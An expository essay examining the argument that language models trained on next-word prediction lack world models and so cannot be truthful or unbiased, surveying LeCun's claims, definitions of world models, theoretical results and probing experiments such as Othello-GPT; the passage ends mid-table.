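# Whether a Language Model Without a World Model Can Be Truthful or Unbiased

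## The argument, and the systems it is about

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on language models, and people ask these chatbots for facts, advice and judgements about other people. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can give truthful and unbiased answers.

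One argument that it cannot starts from the training. A system that has learned only to predict the next word, on this view, has no world model: no internal representation of things, their states and how these change, which it uses to produce its outputs. It does not grasp what its words mean either. Truthfulness, which here means avoiding false statements, requires one or both of these. So does freedom from harmful bias, a systematic dependence of outputs on information that a stated norm rules out, as when a program that ranks job applicants reacts to their sex. Therefore the system can be neither truthful nor unbiased. In numbered steps:

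- P1. A system trained only to predict the next word has no world model.
- P2. Such a system does not grasp the meaning of its words.
- P3. Truthfulness requires a world model, a grasp of meaning, or both.
- P4. Freedom from harmful bias requires a world model, a grasp of meaning, or both.
- P5. Nothing that developers add later, such as further training or a search engine, supplies what is missing.
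- Conclusion. Such a system can be neither truthful nor unbiased, and nobody can make it so.

P1 and P2 are claims about machines, and experiments can provide evidence for or against them. P3 and P4 are claims about what truth and fairness require. Someone who accepts P1 and P2 can still deny them, since a printed tide table gives correct answers about the sea all year without understanding anything. Because of the phrase "or both", a critic who bases truthfulness on a world model alone does not need P2. P5 is easy to leave out, but without it the conclusion covers only the raw predictor, which few people use.

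The argument does not include the converse claim, that a system with a world model would be truthful and fair. A good swindler, for example, has an excellent model of the world and uses it to deceive people.

### LeCun's claim

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for work on neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections among many simple units. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a lecture he gave at Harvard that March, he wrote that auto-regressive language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." These models produce text one piece at a time and take each new piece back in as input. LeCun (2023) had already used the sentence in a July 2023 talk, and he repeated it at New York University in September 2025, in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025). "Factual" is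 close to "truthful", but "non-toxic" covers only part of bias, because toxic text is abusive or hateful, and a system can treat two applicants unequally in polite language.

On the slide with that sentence, LeCun argues that small chances of error compound as an answer grows longer; he does not derive the sentence from P1 to P4. In 2025, he added to this calculation the condition that the errors be independent. Elsewhere in the Harvard deck, he writes that the models "don't know how the world works" and that "they mimic behaviors from the training set", though on another slide he credits them with a "limited world model" rather than none. The deck therefore contains versions of both P1 and the conclusion, but LeCun does not connect them as the numbered argument above does.

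He calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and the redesign he favours is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA system learns to predict an abstract summary of its data and ignores unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf in a video. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025), released the day after the September 2025 talk, applies this training idea to language models.

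In 2026 LeCun is as hostile to language models as before, but his focus has shifted toward human-level intelligence. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. The slides for his April lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), omit the line about factual and non-toxic output but don't withdraw it. He ends them by advising anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on large language models (LLMs). Brown University (2026) quotes him at the lecture calling the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS."

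LeCun now stresses the physical world. His 2024 slides listed mathematics among the things language models do badly, while his 2026 slides open with the question of why AI can win the International Mathematical Olympiad but still cannot clear a dinner table. In July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that the models pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors. In October, The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reported him contrasting systems that understand the real world with "systems that understand language, which turns out to be easy".

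If LeCun meant that last remark literally, he has given up P2. But the remark is hard to reconcile with a BBC interview from the same year, in which he said chatbots can repeat information but lack deep understanding, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de IA de Meta lanza una alternativa a ChatGPT* (2026). It is safer to attribute a form of P1 to LeCun and to look elsewhere for defenders of P2.

LeCun's P1 also relies on a demanding definition of a world model. In the April slides, he defines one as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system, given an observation of that system. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who shares much of his scepticism, defines the term differently, so the two can agree on P1 but mean different things by it.

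One of LeCun's arguments that text provides too little information has changed a good deal. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old had taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model takes in from text. In the 2025 and 2026 slides the two amounts are about equal, at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model, because he had cut his estimate for each optic nerve fibre to a tenth and tripled the number of tokens in the training text. Bytes are in any case a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from the data, since consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, unlike consecutive sentences.

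### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, self-attention lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors for others, so the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

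Take the words "The capital of Turkey is", and suppose for simplicity that each city's name is one token. A half-trained model might assign these (invented) probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Loss if this is what the writer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Istanbul | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Izmir | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The remaining 0.04 goes to all other tokens together. The last column is the cross-entropy loss, the penalty that drives the training. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token the writer actually used. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and the cost climbs steeply as p nears zero. Over a text of N tokens the loss is the average:

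L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths, often billions of them, in a direction that would have slightly reduced the loss. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens from books, websites, articles and computer code to produce a pretrained model. To generate text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again.

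Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If a careless writer put "Istanbul", the model pays 1.90 for having favoured Ankara, and the next adjustment moves it towards the error. Suppose that a fraction q of writers put Ankara after this phrase and the rest put Istanbul, and that nothing earlier in the text gives away which. A model that assigns Ankara the probability p, and Istanbul 1 − p, has an average loss of

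−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this with respect to p is zero when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which happens only at p = q. If nine writers in ten are right, the best possible predictor assigns the wrong city a probability of one in ten, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

Usually, though, the earlier text does indicate whether the writer will name the right capital. A model that can tell an encyclopaedia from a careless travel post achieves a lower loss by giving Ankara a high probability in the encyclopaedia and Istanbul more probability in the post. Training therefore rewards learning who makes which mistakes, as well as learning the capitals. Critics can point out that the objective does not reward truth as such, and defenders that predicting well may require a model to learn a great many truths.

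### What developers add

A pretrained model continues text. If asked a question, it may well produce three more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers train it further to make it into an assistant model, which answers questions. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview about the limits of language models (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes the main methods. In one, experts write good answers and developers train the model on them. In another, the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and training raises the scores of the ones people liked. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, so no human rater is needed.

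The label "next-word predictor" therefore only partly fits an assistant model. The model does emit text one token at a time, but its later training rewarded approval or correctness, so the argument about q and p in the last few paragraphs does not apply to it unchanged. LeCun doubts that the later training helps much. He argues that possible questions are endless, so there is always a long tail of questions outside the range of that training on which a system that looked brilliant produces nonsense. This argument supports P5, but its strength depends on how far the training generalises beyond the questions it covers, which is an empirical question.

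Critics made the original argument about systems that learn from and produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now also accept images, query search engines, run programs and write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. In 2023 and 2024, LeCun listed using search engines and calculators among the things language models do badly, but assistants now use such tools routinely. Adding images need not change the basic design. LeCun notes in the 2025 slides that a token may represent a patch of an image or a segment of speech, and the same kind of predictor can process it.

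LeCun uses "pure LLM" for a system that simply emits one token after another. In the interview, he acknowledges that some systems have a language model write many candidate answers and a second network rate them. He no longer counts these as pure, though he calls the procedure a very primitive form of search. Additions to a pure LLM can challenge particular premises of the argument. Images bear on P2 because they may provide grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about through perception, action or causal history. Searching outside sources bears on P5 because it brings in evidence from outside the model, which may be up to date but may also be wrong. Training on problems with checkable answers also bears on P5, because correct solutions are rewarded however rare they were in the training text.

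### How researchers look inside

Good answers alone cannot settle P1 or P2. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, whose makers had stored in advance a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it. It would converse as well as an adult, but only by looking up its replies. Millière and Buckner report that most philosophers conclude that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers as well as on what the answers are. The worry is also practical, because neural networks can memorise millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, and a training set that covers much of the internet may contain the questions a tester asks.

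Researchers therefore examine the vectors, most often with a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to identify a given fact from a model's internal activity. For example, a model might process thousands of short stories in which someone moves a key from a drawer to a pocket, or back again. At the end of each story, the researcher records the vector in some layer and labels it with the key's location. The probe is trained to predict the label from the vector. If it then succeeds on stories that weren't in its training data, the model's activity contains information about the key's location.

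A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. A very powerful probe can also compute the answer from traces of the words, so its success doesn't show that the model had computed the answer. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing its results with those from an untrained model or from scrambled labels.

In an intervention, the researcher changes the vector while the model is running, so that the probe would read "drawer" instead of "pocket". If the model then writes that the woman opened the drawer to fetch her key, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the model was using that information to produce its output. The definition of a world model requires this use, so a successful intervention is much stronger evidence than a successful probe. It establishes the point only for the facts and the kind of text that the researcher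 tested.

### Three versions of the argument

Critics mean different things when they deny that language models have world models. Three versions of the argument are worth considering separately, because evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

Version 1 holds that the model represents only distributional information, which is what can be learned from which words occur with which others. Blockhead is the extreme case, since it has only stored strings. Millière and Buckner propose to treat the Blockhead hypothesis as the one to refute, and they judge it false of language models, which can blend abstract patterns from their training text into new outputs as well as copy.

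Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued against the same version in a public debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported. He said that a simple prediction objective, at sufficient scale, can produce complex machinery, just as evolution's simple rule produced complex organisms. He pointed to models that solve Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and to studies that find internal pathways for mathematics which nobody programmed. The analogy with evolution shows only that such machinery is possible. The unseen problems are better evidence because models can't solve them by plain lookup, though a defender of Version 1 can still say the models use patterns general enough to cover new cases. The studies of internal pathways are the most direct test of the three.

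Under Version 2, the model may represent something, but not the world its words are about. A model might keep track of grammar, of who is speaking, even of the pieces in a chess game written out move by move, and still have nothing that corresponds to a wet plate sliding off a table. LeCun's position in 2026 is a form of Version 2. A successful intervention on the model's representation of the chess position would refute Version 1 but not Version 2, since a critic can reply that a game of chess is hardly more than a text. Evidence against Version 2 has to concern things that exist apart from the text, such as places, dates or physical objects. Which of these things the model represents also matters, because predicting poorly how plates slide is a serious fault in a household robot, but it is much less clear why it should stop a chatbot from naming the right capital.

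In Version 3, the model represents what people think without separating fact from error and prejudice. LeCun's remark about mimicking the training set fits this version, as does the computational linguist Philip Resnik's argument that harmful bias follows from the design of language models. Version 3 could be true even if P1 and P2 were both false. A detailed representation of human opinion is a kind of world model, one of people and their beliefs, and a system could hardly have one without some grasp of what the opinions mean. In this version, the problem comes from the training objective. In the example of the Turkish capital, that objective drew the model towards q, the share of writers who got the capital right. To refute Version 3, a defender has to show that the model's internal activity distinguishes true statements from popular ones, and facts from stereotypes, and that its answers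 reflect these distinctions.

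## What a world model is, and whether good prediction needs one

Whether P1 is true depends on what counts as a world model, and researchers have no agreed definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that the term is used for models of how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Researchers widely agree that a world model can leave things out. The same paper requires it to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose, much as a subway map can omit the streets above.

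### Three definitions

*Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (Marcus, June 2025) defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities in some slice of the world. The definition doesn't mention prediction or action. An ant has a world model in this sense because it keeps a running estimate of its position as it wanders and can walk straight home. A database of people and their addresses has one too.

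Marcus applies the definition strictly, though. He complains that nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds everything it has learned about a given person, as a programmer could with a database. But a representation might be persistent, stable and updatable even if it were spread across thousands of connection strengths that nobody could identify. Marcus is therefore adding a condition, that the model be explicit.

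LeCun defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from a given state and an imagined action. In LeCun and Manyika's interview, he explains that a system with such a model can plan by imagining sequences of actions and choosing the one that leads closest to its goal. In his April 2026 slides, he contrasts this with systems that go straight from a state to an action, which is how he thinks agents built on language models work. He does not count video generators or digital twins, which are detailed simulated copies of a real machine or place, as world models.

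*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) similarly requires a world model to have an internal state that summarises more than the current observation, changes in a way that helps predict what comes next, and reflects the consequences of an agent's actions. A network that encoded only where every city lies would not qualify, because it does not model change.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a weaker definition that experimenters can test. Suppose that a network reads a text and computes an internal vector z on the way to its output. It contains a world model if some simple function of z yields a simplified description of the world that produced the text:

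g(z) = φ(w)

Here w is the state of the world, φ reduces it to a description of the features of interest, and g is the simple readout, in practice a probe. The definition excludes two trivial cases. In the first, an equally simple readout works on the raw input, so the network has contributed nothing. In the second, it works on the output, so the task itself forced the network to compute the description. The description must also affect the network's output. The definition does not require the network to represent the effects of actions.

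Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit's activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. By this definition, the unit is a small world model of the reviewer's feelings.

### Four test cases

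Some ordinary systems have a world model under one definition but not under another. In this table, Marcus's verdicts on chess programs and Wikipedia come from his column, and Li and colleagues themselves say that a lookup table doesn't qualify. The other verdicts come from applying each definition as worded.

| | Marcus | LeCun | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
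| Wikipedia | Yes | No | No |
| Lookup table of games | No | Yes, if only its answers count | No |
| Person with a false map | Yes | Yes, but a poor one | Only where the map is right |

A traditional chess program has a world model under any common definition, because it stores the board, updates it after every move, and works out the position that a candidate move would produce.

Marcus credits Wikipedia with "a pretty good model of the world" because its editors keep it up to date. But Wikipedia fails LeCun's test because an article about a dam cannot compute what would happen if someone opened the gates. It also fails the test of Li and colleagues because its output is the stored text, and no internal state produces it.

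The lookup table is a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by finding the moves so far in a stored list. Tic-tac-toe has only 255,168 possible games, so the list would fit on a laptop. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. But it takes a position and a move and returns the next position, which is what LeCun asks of a world model. He could exclude it by requiring a world model to predict in an abstract representation, but then good predictions would not be enough to show that a system has one, and someone would have to look inside the system.

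Finally, a traveller whose mental map of a city has two bridges in the wrong order has a world model by Marcus's definition, which does not require accuracy. She also has one by LeCun's definition, because she predicts that a left turn will bring her to the station, even though she is wrong. The definition g(z) = φ(w) is the strictest about accuracy, though it requires the least in other respects. It holds only for the parts of the city that her map gets right, and it would hold for almost nothing if she had learned the map of a different city.

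A definition can also be so broad that it makes P1 trivially false. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how actions change states. A language model fits this definition because its states are sequences of tokens and its only action, adding a token, produces a longer sequence. This is formally correct, but the world being modeled is the text, and no critic denies that language models predict text. Marcus concedes that on a broad enough reading of "state", any sort of model might count.

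The argument is valid only if P1 and P3 use "world model" in the same sense, so a critic cannot defend P1 under one definition and P3 under another. In LeCun's demanding sense, P1 may well be true of a pure language model, but P3 is hard to believe, because stating the capital of Turkey does not require predicting the results of any action. In the weaker sense of Li and colleagues, P3 is more plausible, since it is hard to see how a system could answer a wide range of new questions correctly if nothing inside it corresponded to the facts. But a few successful interventions would then refute P1.

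"World model" here has the meaning given at the start, except where a particular researcher's definition is being discussed. That meaning requires more than Li and colleagues' definition, because it includes change, and less than LeCun's, because the change need not result from the system's own actions.

### A wrong model and no model

Critics often support P1 by listing mistakes. Mistakes alone can't distinguish a system with a wrong world model from a system with none, and everyone's picture of the world is wrong somewhere. The pattern of the mistakes is more informative. The traveller whose map misplaces the bridges goes wrong at those bridges every time, from any direction, and one correction to her map fixes all of these errors. Someone who has memorised separate directions for each journey may find a bridge from the north but miss it from the south, and correcting the directions for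 one journey leaves the others unchanged.

Marcus gives an example of the scattered kind. A language model described the actor Harry Shearer as British, although he was born in Los Angeles, as his Wikipedia page states. He adds that ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American another, depending on small details of the context. This is better evidence of an unstable model of Shearer, or of none, than of a false one. But a system that represented what different writers believe, as in Version 3 of the argument, would also switch its answer if the context suggested a misinformed writer.

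One unstable entry is also poor evidence about everything else. Li and colleagues introduce the term "local world model" for a world model that works on only some kinds of input, and they speculate that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If they are right, a language model may have a world model of one subject but not another, so P1 has to be tested separately for each subject.

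### The subway argument

The theoretical case against P1 is that predicting text well enough requires a world model. Chalmers (2023) gives a short version in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* He grants that training only minimises prediction error, but says we can't infer from this what the trained system does when it runs. He argues that a robust model of the New York subway will help a lot in predicting talk about it. He thinks it plausible that neural networks can in principle have such models, and that systems with them will eventually predict better than systems without. If so, reducing prediction error far enough, over a wide enough range of text, ought to produce world models.

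A model can complete the sentence "She boarded an uptown 6 train at Grand Central and got off at the second stop, which was" by copying the ending if it has seen the sentence before. Otherwise it needs the order of the stations. The New York subway has more than 400 stations, so there are over 160,000 pairs of starting point and destination, even without counting closed lines or missed connections. A list of the stations on each line is far shorter than a list of every journey, and it also covers journeys that nobody has written about. Training on varied text therefore favors a system that has something like a map of the subway.

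Chalmers treated this as a claim about what sufficiently good prediction would require. He considered it an empirical question whether existing systems had reached that point, and he described the models of 2023 as often fragile, with frequent contradictions.

### The hidden coin

An example shows what the best possible prediction involves. A source has two coins. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%. The source is equally likely to start with either coin, and it prints the result of each toss. After each toss, it switches to the other coin with probability 0.1. The predictor sees only the printed results.

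Let b be the probability, given the tosses so far, that the source will use coin A next. The chance of heads is then

0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b

At the start b is 0.5. Suppose the first toss is heads. The probability that it came from coin A is 0.9, and the possible swap pulls this back to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Now suppose the second toss is tails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

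(0.1 × 0.82) / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.18) ≈ 0.336

After the next possible swap, b is about 0.369, so the chance of heads is about 0.395. If tails comes first and heads second, the same steps give 0.605.

Both histories contain one head and one tail, so a predictor that only counts heads gives them the same forecast and gets at least one wrong. Each value of b gives a different correct forecast, so a predictor that is always right has to distinguish any two histories that lead to different values of b. Researchers call the probabilities of the hidden states, given everything observed so far, a belief state. The ideal predictor has to keep an estimate of which coin the source is using, even though the source never prints this.

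Some evidence suggests that neural networks learn to do this. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a source with three hidden states. A belief state for this source consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Theory predicts that the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers recorded the network's internal vectors at every position and looked for a plane in the space of those vectors that matched the triangle. They found one, and the pattern in it closely resembled the predicted fractal. The resemblance was also closer when the network's loss was lower.

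The match shows that the vectors contain the belief state, and the link with the loss suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network uses it. The source was also tiny compared with the sources of human writing. In the two-coin case, the result would not satisfy Li and colleagues, because anyone can calculate b from the forecast, so the network has to compute it to do the task. Predicting the next word of ordinary text often doesn't require computing the belief state. If a story mentions that a key is in a coat pocket and then describes the weather, the key's location hardly affects the next word, but it matters a page later, when someone needs to open the door. A transformer doesn't have to carry the location in the meantime, because it can go back to the earlier text. Dubois notes that language models work out their state afresh from the context at each step rather than storing it.

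### What the theorems prove

The best-known general result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that controls some part of the world, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. According to Li and colleagues, Conant and Ashby interpreted their theorem as showing that a minimal regulator, one with no unnecessary complexity, must be an isomorphic model of the system it regulates, meaning that its states correspond one to one with that system's states. Li and colleagues were inspired by that idea, but they see no immediate use for the theorem with neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice. The theorem is also about control, while language models are pretrained to predict.

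Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more precise result about agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent pursues goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence. They also assume that, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

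Richens and colleagues show how to recover the rules of the environment from the agent's choices alone. Imagine a robot with a lever that sometimes opens a door. Offer it a choice between two tasks: pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most 30 times, or pull it 100 times and have it open more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the likelier task. Repeat the offer with other numbers, and the point at which its choice flips reveals roughly how often the lever works. In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent, then

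|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.2, an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals in a row yields an estimate of P accurate to within about 0.11, and one that can handle 501 yields an estimate accurate to within about 0.035. Even an agent that fails often must encode its environment's rules in its choices if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

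They also tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals of every length, but the average error of the recovered rules still shrank at about the rate the formula predicts as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents.

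Richens and Tom Everitt proved earlier, in 2024, that an agent able to adapt to enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. For example, someone can use a falling barometer to prepare for storms without knowing which causes which, but they need to know once people start adjusting the barometer by hand.

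These results suggest that a capable agent needs some information about how its world works. They give less support to the claim that it has a world model in the sense used here. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices encode the information, but they state that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem. It would contain a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition, but not by that of Li and colleagues.

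Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all lie one step ahead needs no world model, even if it performs perfectly. Language models are only loosely comparable to such an agent, even though pretraining scores them one token at a time. The agent only has to choose an action, while a language model has to assign probabilities, and the coin example shows how much exact probabilities can require. The main theorem does not transfer neatly either. It assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which is false for text, at least if the states are token sequences, because each new token makes the sequence longer and it cannot return to an earlier state.

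### From ideal predictors to trained ones

All these arguments concern predictors that are optimal, or agents that are competent across a wide range of goals. Actual training stops short of the optimum, and a system can get surprisingly close by other means. In the coin example, the average loss per toss over a long run works out as follows:

| What the predictor uses | Average loss per toss |
|---|---|
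| Nothing (always forecasts 0.5) | 0.693 |
| The last toss | 0.556 |
| The last two tosses | 0.537 |
| The full belief state | about 0.531 |

A predictor that uses the last two tosses needs only a table with four entries, yet it achieves about 96% of the possible improvement over blind guessing. Tracking the hidden coin would add only the remaining 4% or so, and training on limited data might never produce a predictor that does this.

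Trained networks pick up shortcuts like this. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often put rulers next to the malignant ones. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues more generally that a model can predict sequences very well by learning a large collection of idiosyncratic rules, without any model of what produced the sequences. Such rules tend to fail when conditions change. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

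This objection shows that good prediction does not prove that a network has a world model. It does not establish P1, because a network can have both a model and shallow rules. Li and colleagues think many networks may have both, in which case the model would explain only part of their behaviour. The balance between the two should also vary with the subject. A short list of rules works for two coins, but as a subway system expands, the list needed for its journeys grows much faster than the map does.

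Different hidden worlds can also produce the same data. A source with one coin and a magnet that an operator occasionally reverses could print the same sequences as the source with two coins. However well a system predicted the sequences, it could not tell which source produced them. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) treats learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables behind the data, and acknowledges that this problem seems to make success unlikely. It argues that training procedures favour some solutions over others, so a network may still settle on the right variables. That depends on whether the favoured solutions happen to match the world.

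For language models, the most important ambiguity in "world model" is whether it means a model of writers or of the things they write about. People write the text, so the hidden state that matters most for prediction is often what the writer knows, wants or feels. The unit that Radford and colleagues found tracked the reviewer's pleasure, which is only indirectly a fact about the product. A critic can accept every step of the subway argument and conclude only that a language model needs a model of people who talk about the subway.

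The reply is that these people's statements agree because the tracks run where they do. Thousands of passengers, engineers and novelists name the same stations in the same order, and the most compact way to predict their statements is to represent that order. The represented order will match the real one as long as the writers' errors differ. If every text repeated the same outdated map, the best predictor would represent that map.

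## What experiments have found inside language models

The cleanest tests of P1 use board games, because a short program can compute the true position after any list of moves. Researchers can then compare that position with the one a probe decodes from the network.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers wrote each game as a list of squares and trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square, without giving it the board, the rules or the discs' colours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games by championship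 players.

On games outside the training data, the random-game version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another version on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

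They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only form weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe with two layers got only 1.7% wrong at best. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the two-layer probe was not simply working out the board from traces of the moves.

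The researchers then changed the vectors until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move omitted as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, they altered the board to a position that no legal game can reach, and the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No stored game contains such a position, so a network that only looked up or blended remembered games would have had no basis for predicting the legal moves. For this network, the result refutes Version 1 of the argument, according to which a language model represents only which tokens occur together.

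Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. No weighted sum can undo that alternation, which is why the first linear probes had failed. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. The researchers could flip a disc in the model's encoding of the board just by adding a vector pointing in the "mine" direction, and this worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method.

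They also found that the network encodes which discs have just changed colour. When they removed that signal for one disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. Measured against those legal moves, the predictions had 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the intervention. This finding is relevant because the definition of a world model used here requires representing how things change as well as how they are.

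The board representation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does, however. From about the thirtieth move, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and his colleagues think this is probably because few squares are empty late in the game and most of those are legal, so a rough rule is enough to find the legal ones.

Interventions on the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several parallel mechanisms.

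Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so it is not obvious why a next-move predictor would encode them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces this to two effects. Training adjusts what the network computes at earlier moves to reduce errors on later ones, and the network uses the same connection strengths at every position. Both effects lead the network to encode squares it does not need yet, although probes read these squares less accurately than the ones that matter immediately. Blocking the first effect in small models trained on children's stories raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could still read most grammatical features about as well as before.

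The Othello-GPT result has been reproduced with other network designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy, though this is still evidence about one game.

### Why a legal next step proves little

A program with no model of a game can make legal moves almost all the time. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

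Different states often allow the same next step. Two street corners may both let a driver turn north or east, and differ only in that the northern route from one of them reaches a dead end three blocks later. A theorem from the 1950s, due to John Myhill and Anil Nerode, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of steps will tell them apart, once states that behave identically have been merged. That sequence may be long, in which case a test of single steps will miss the difference. A model whose next steps were always right would have recovered the whole structure, but one that is right 99.9% of the time might still be far from recovering it.

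Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. They took pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi records and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. They wrote each journey as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next direction. They made one set of training journeys from shortest paths, another from shortest paths after randomly changing the street lengths to simulate traffic, and a third from random routes.

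If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, they can be continued in the same ways, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. The "same place" column below shows how often this happened.

| Training journeys | Legal next turns | Probe finds the corner | Same place, same continuations | Valid journeys, no detours | Valid journeys, 10% detours |
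|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | ~100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | ~100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

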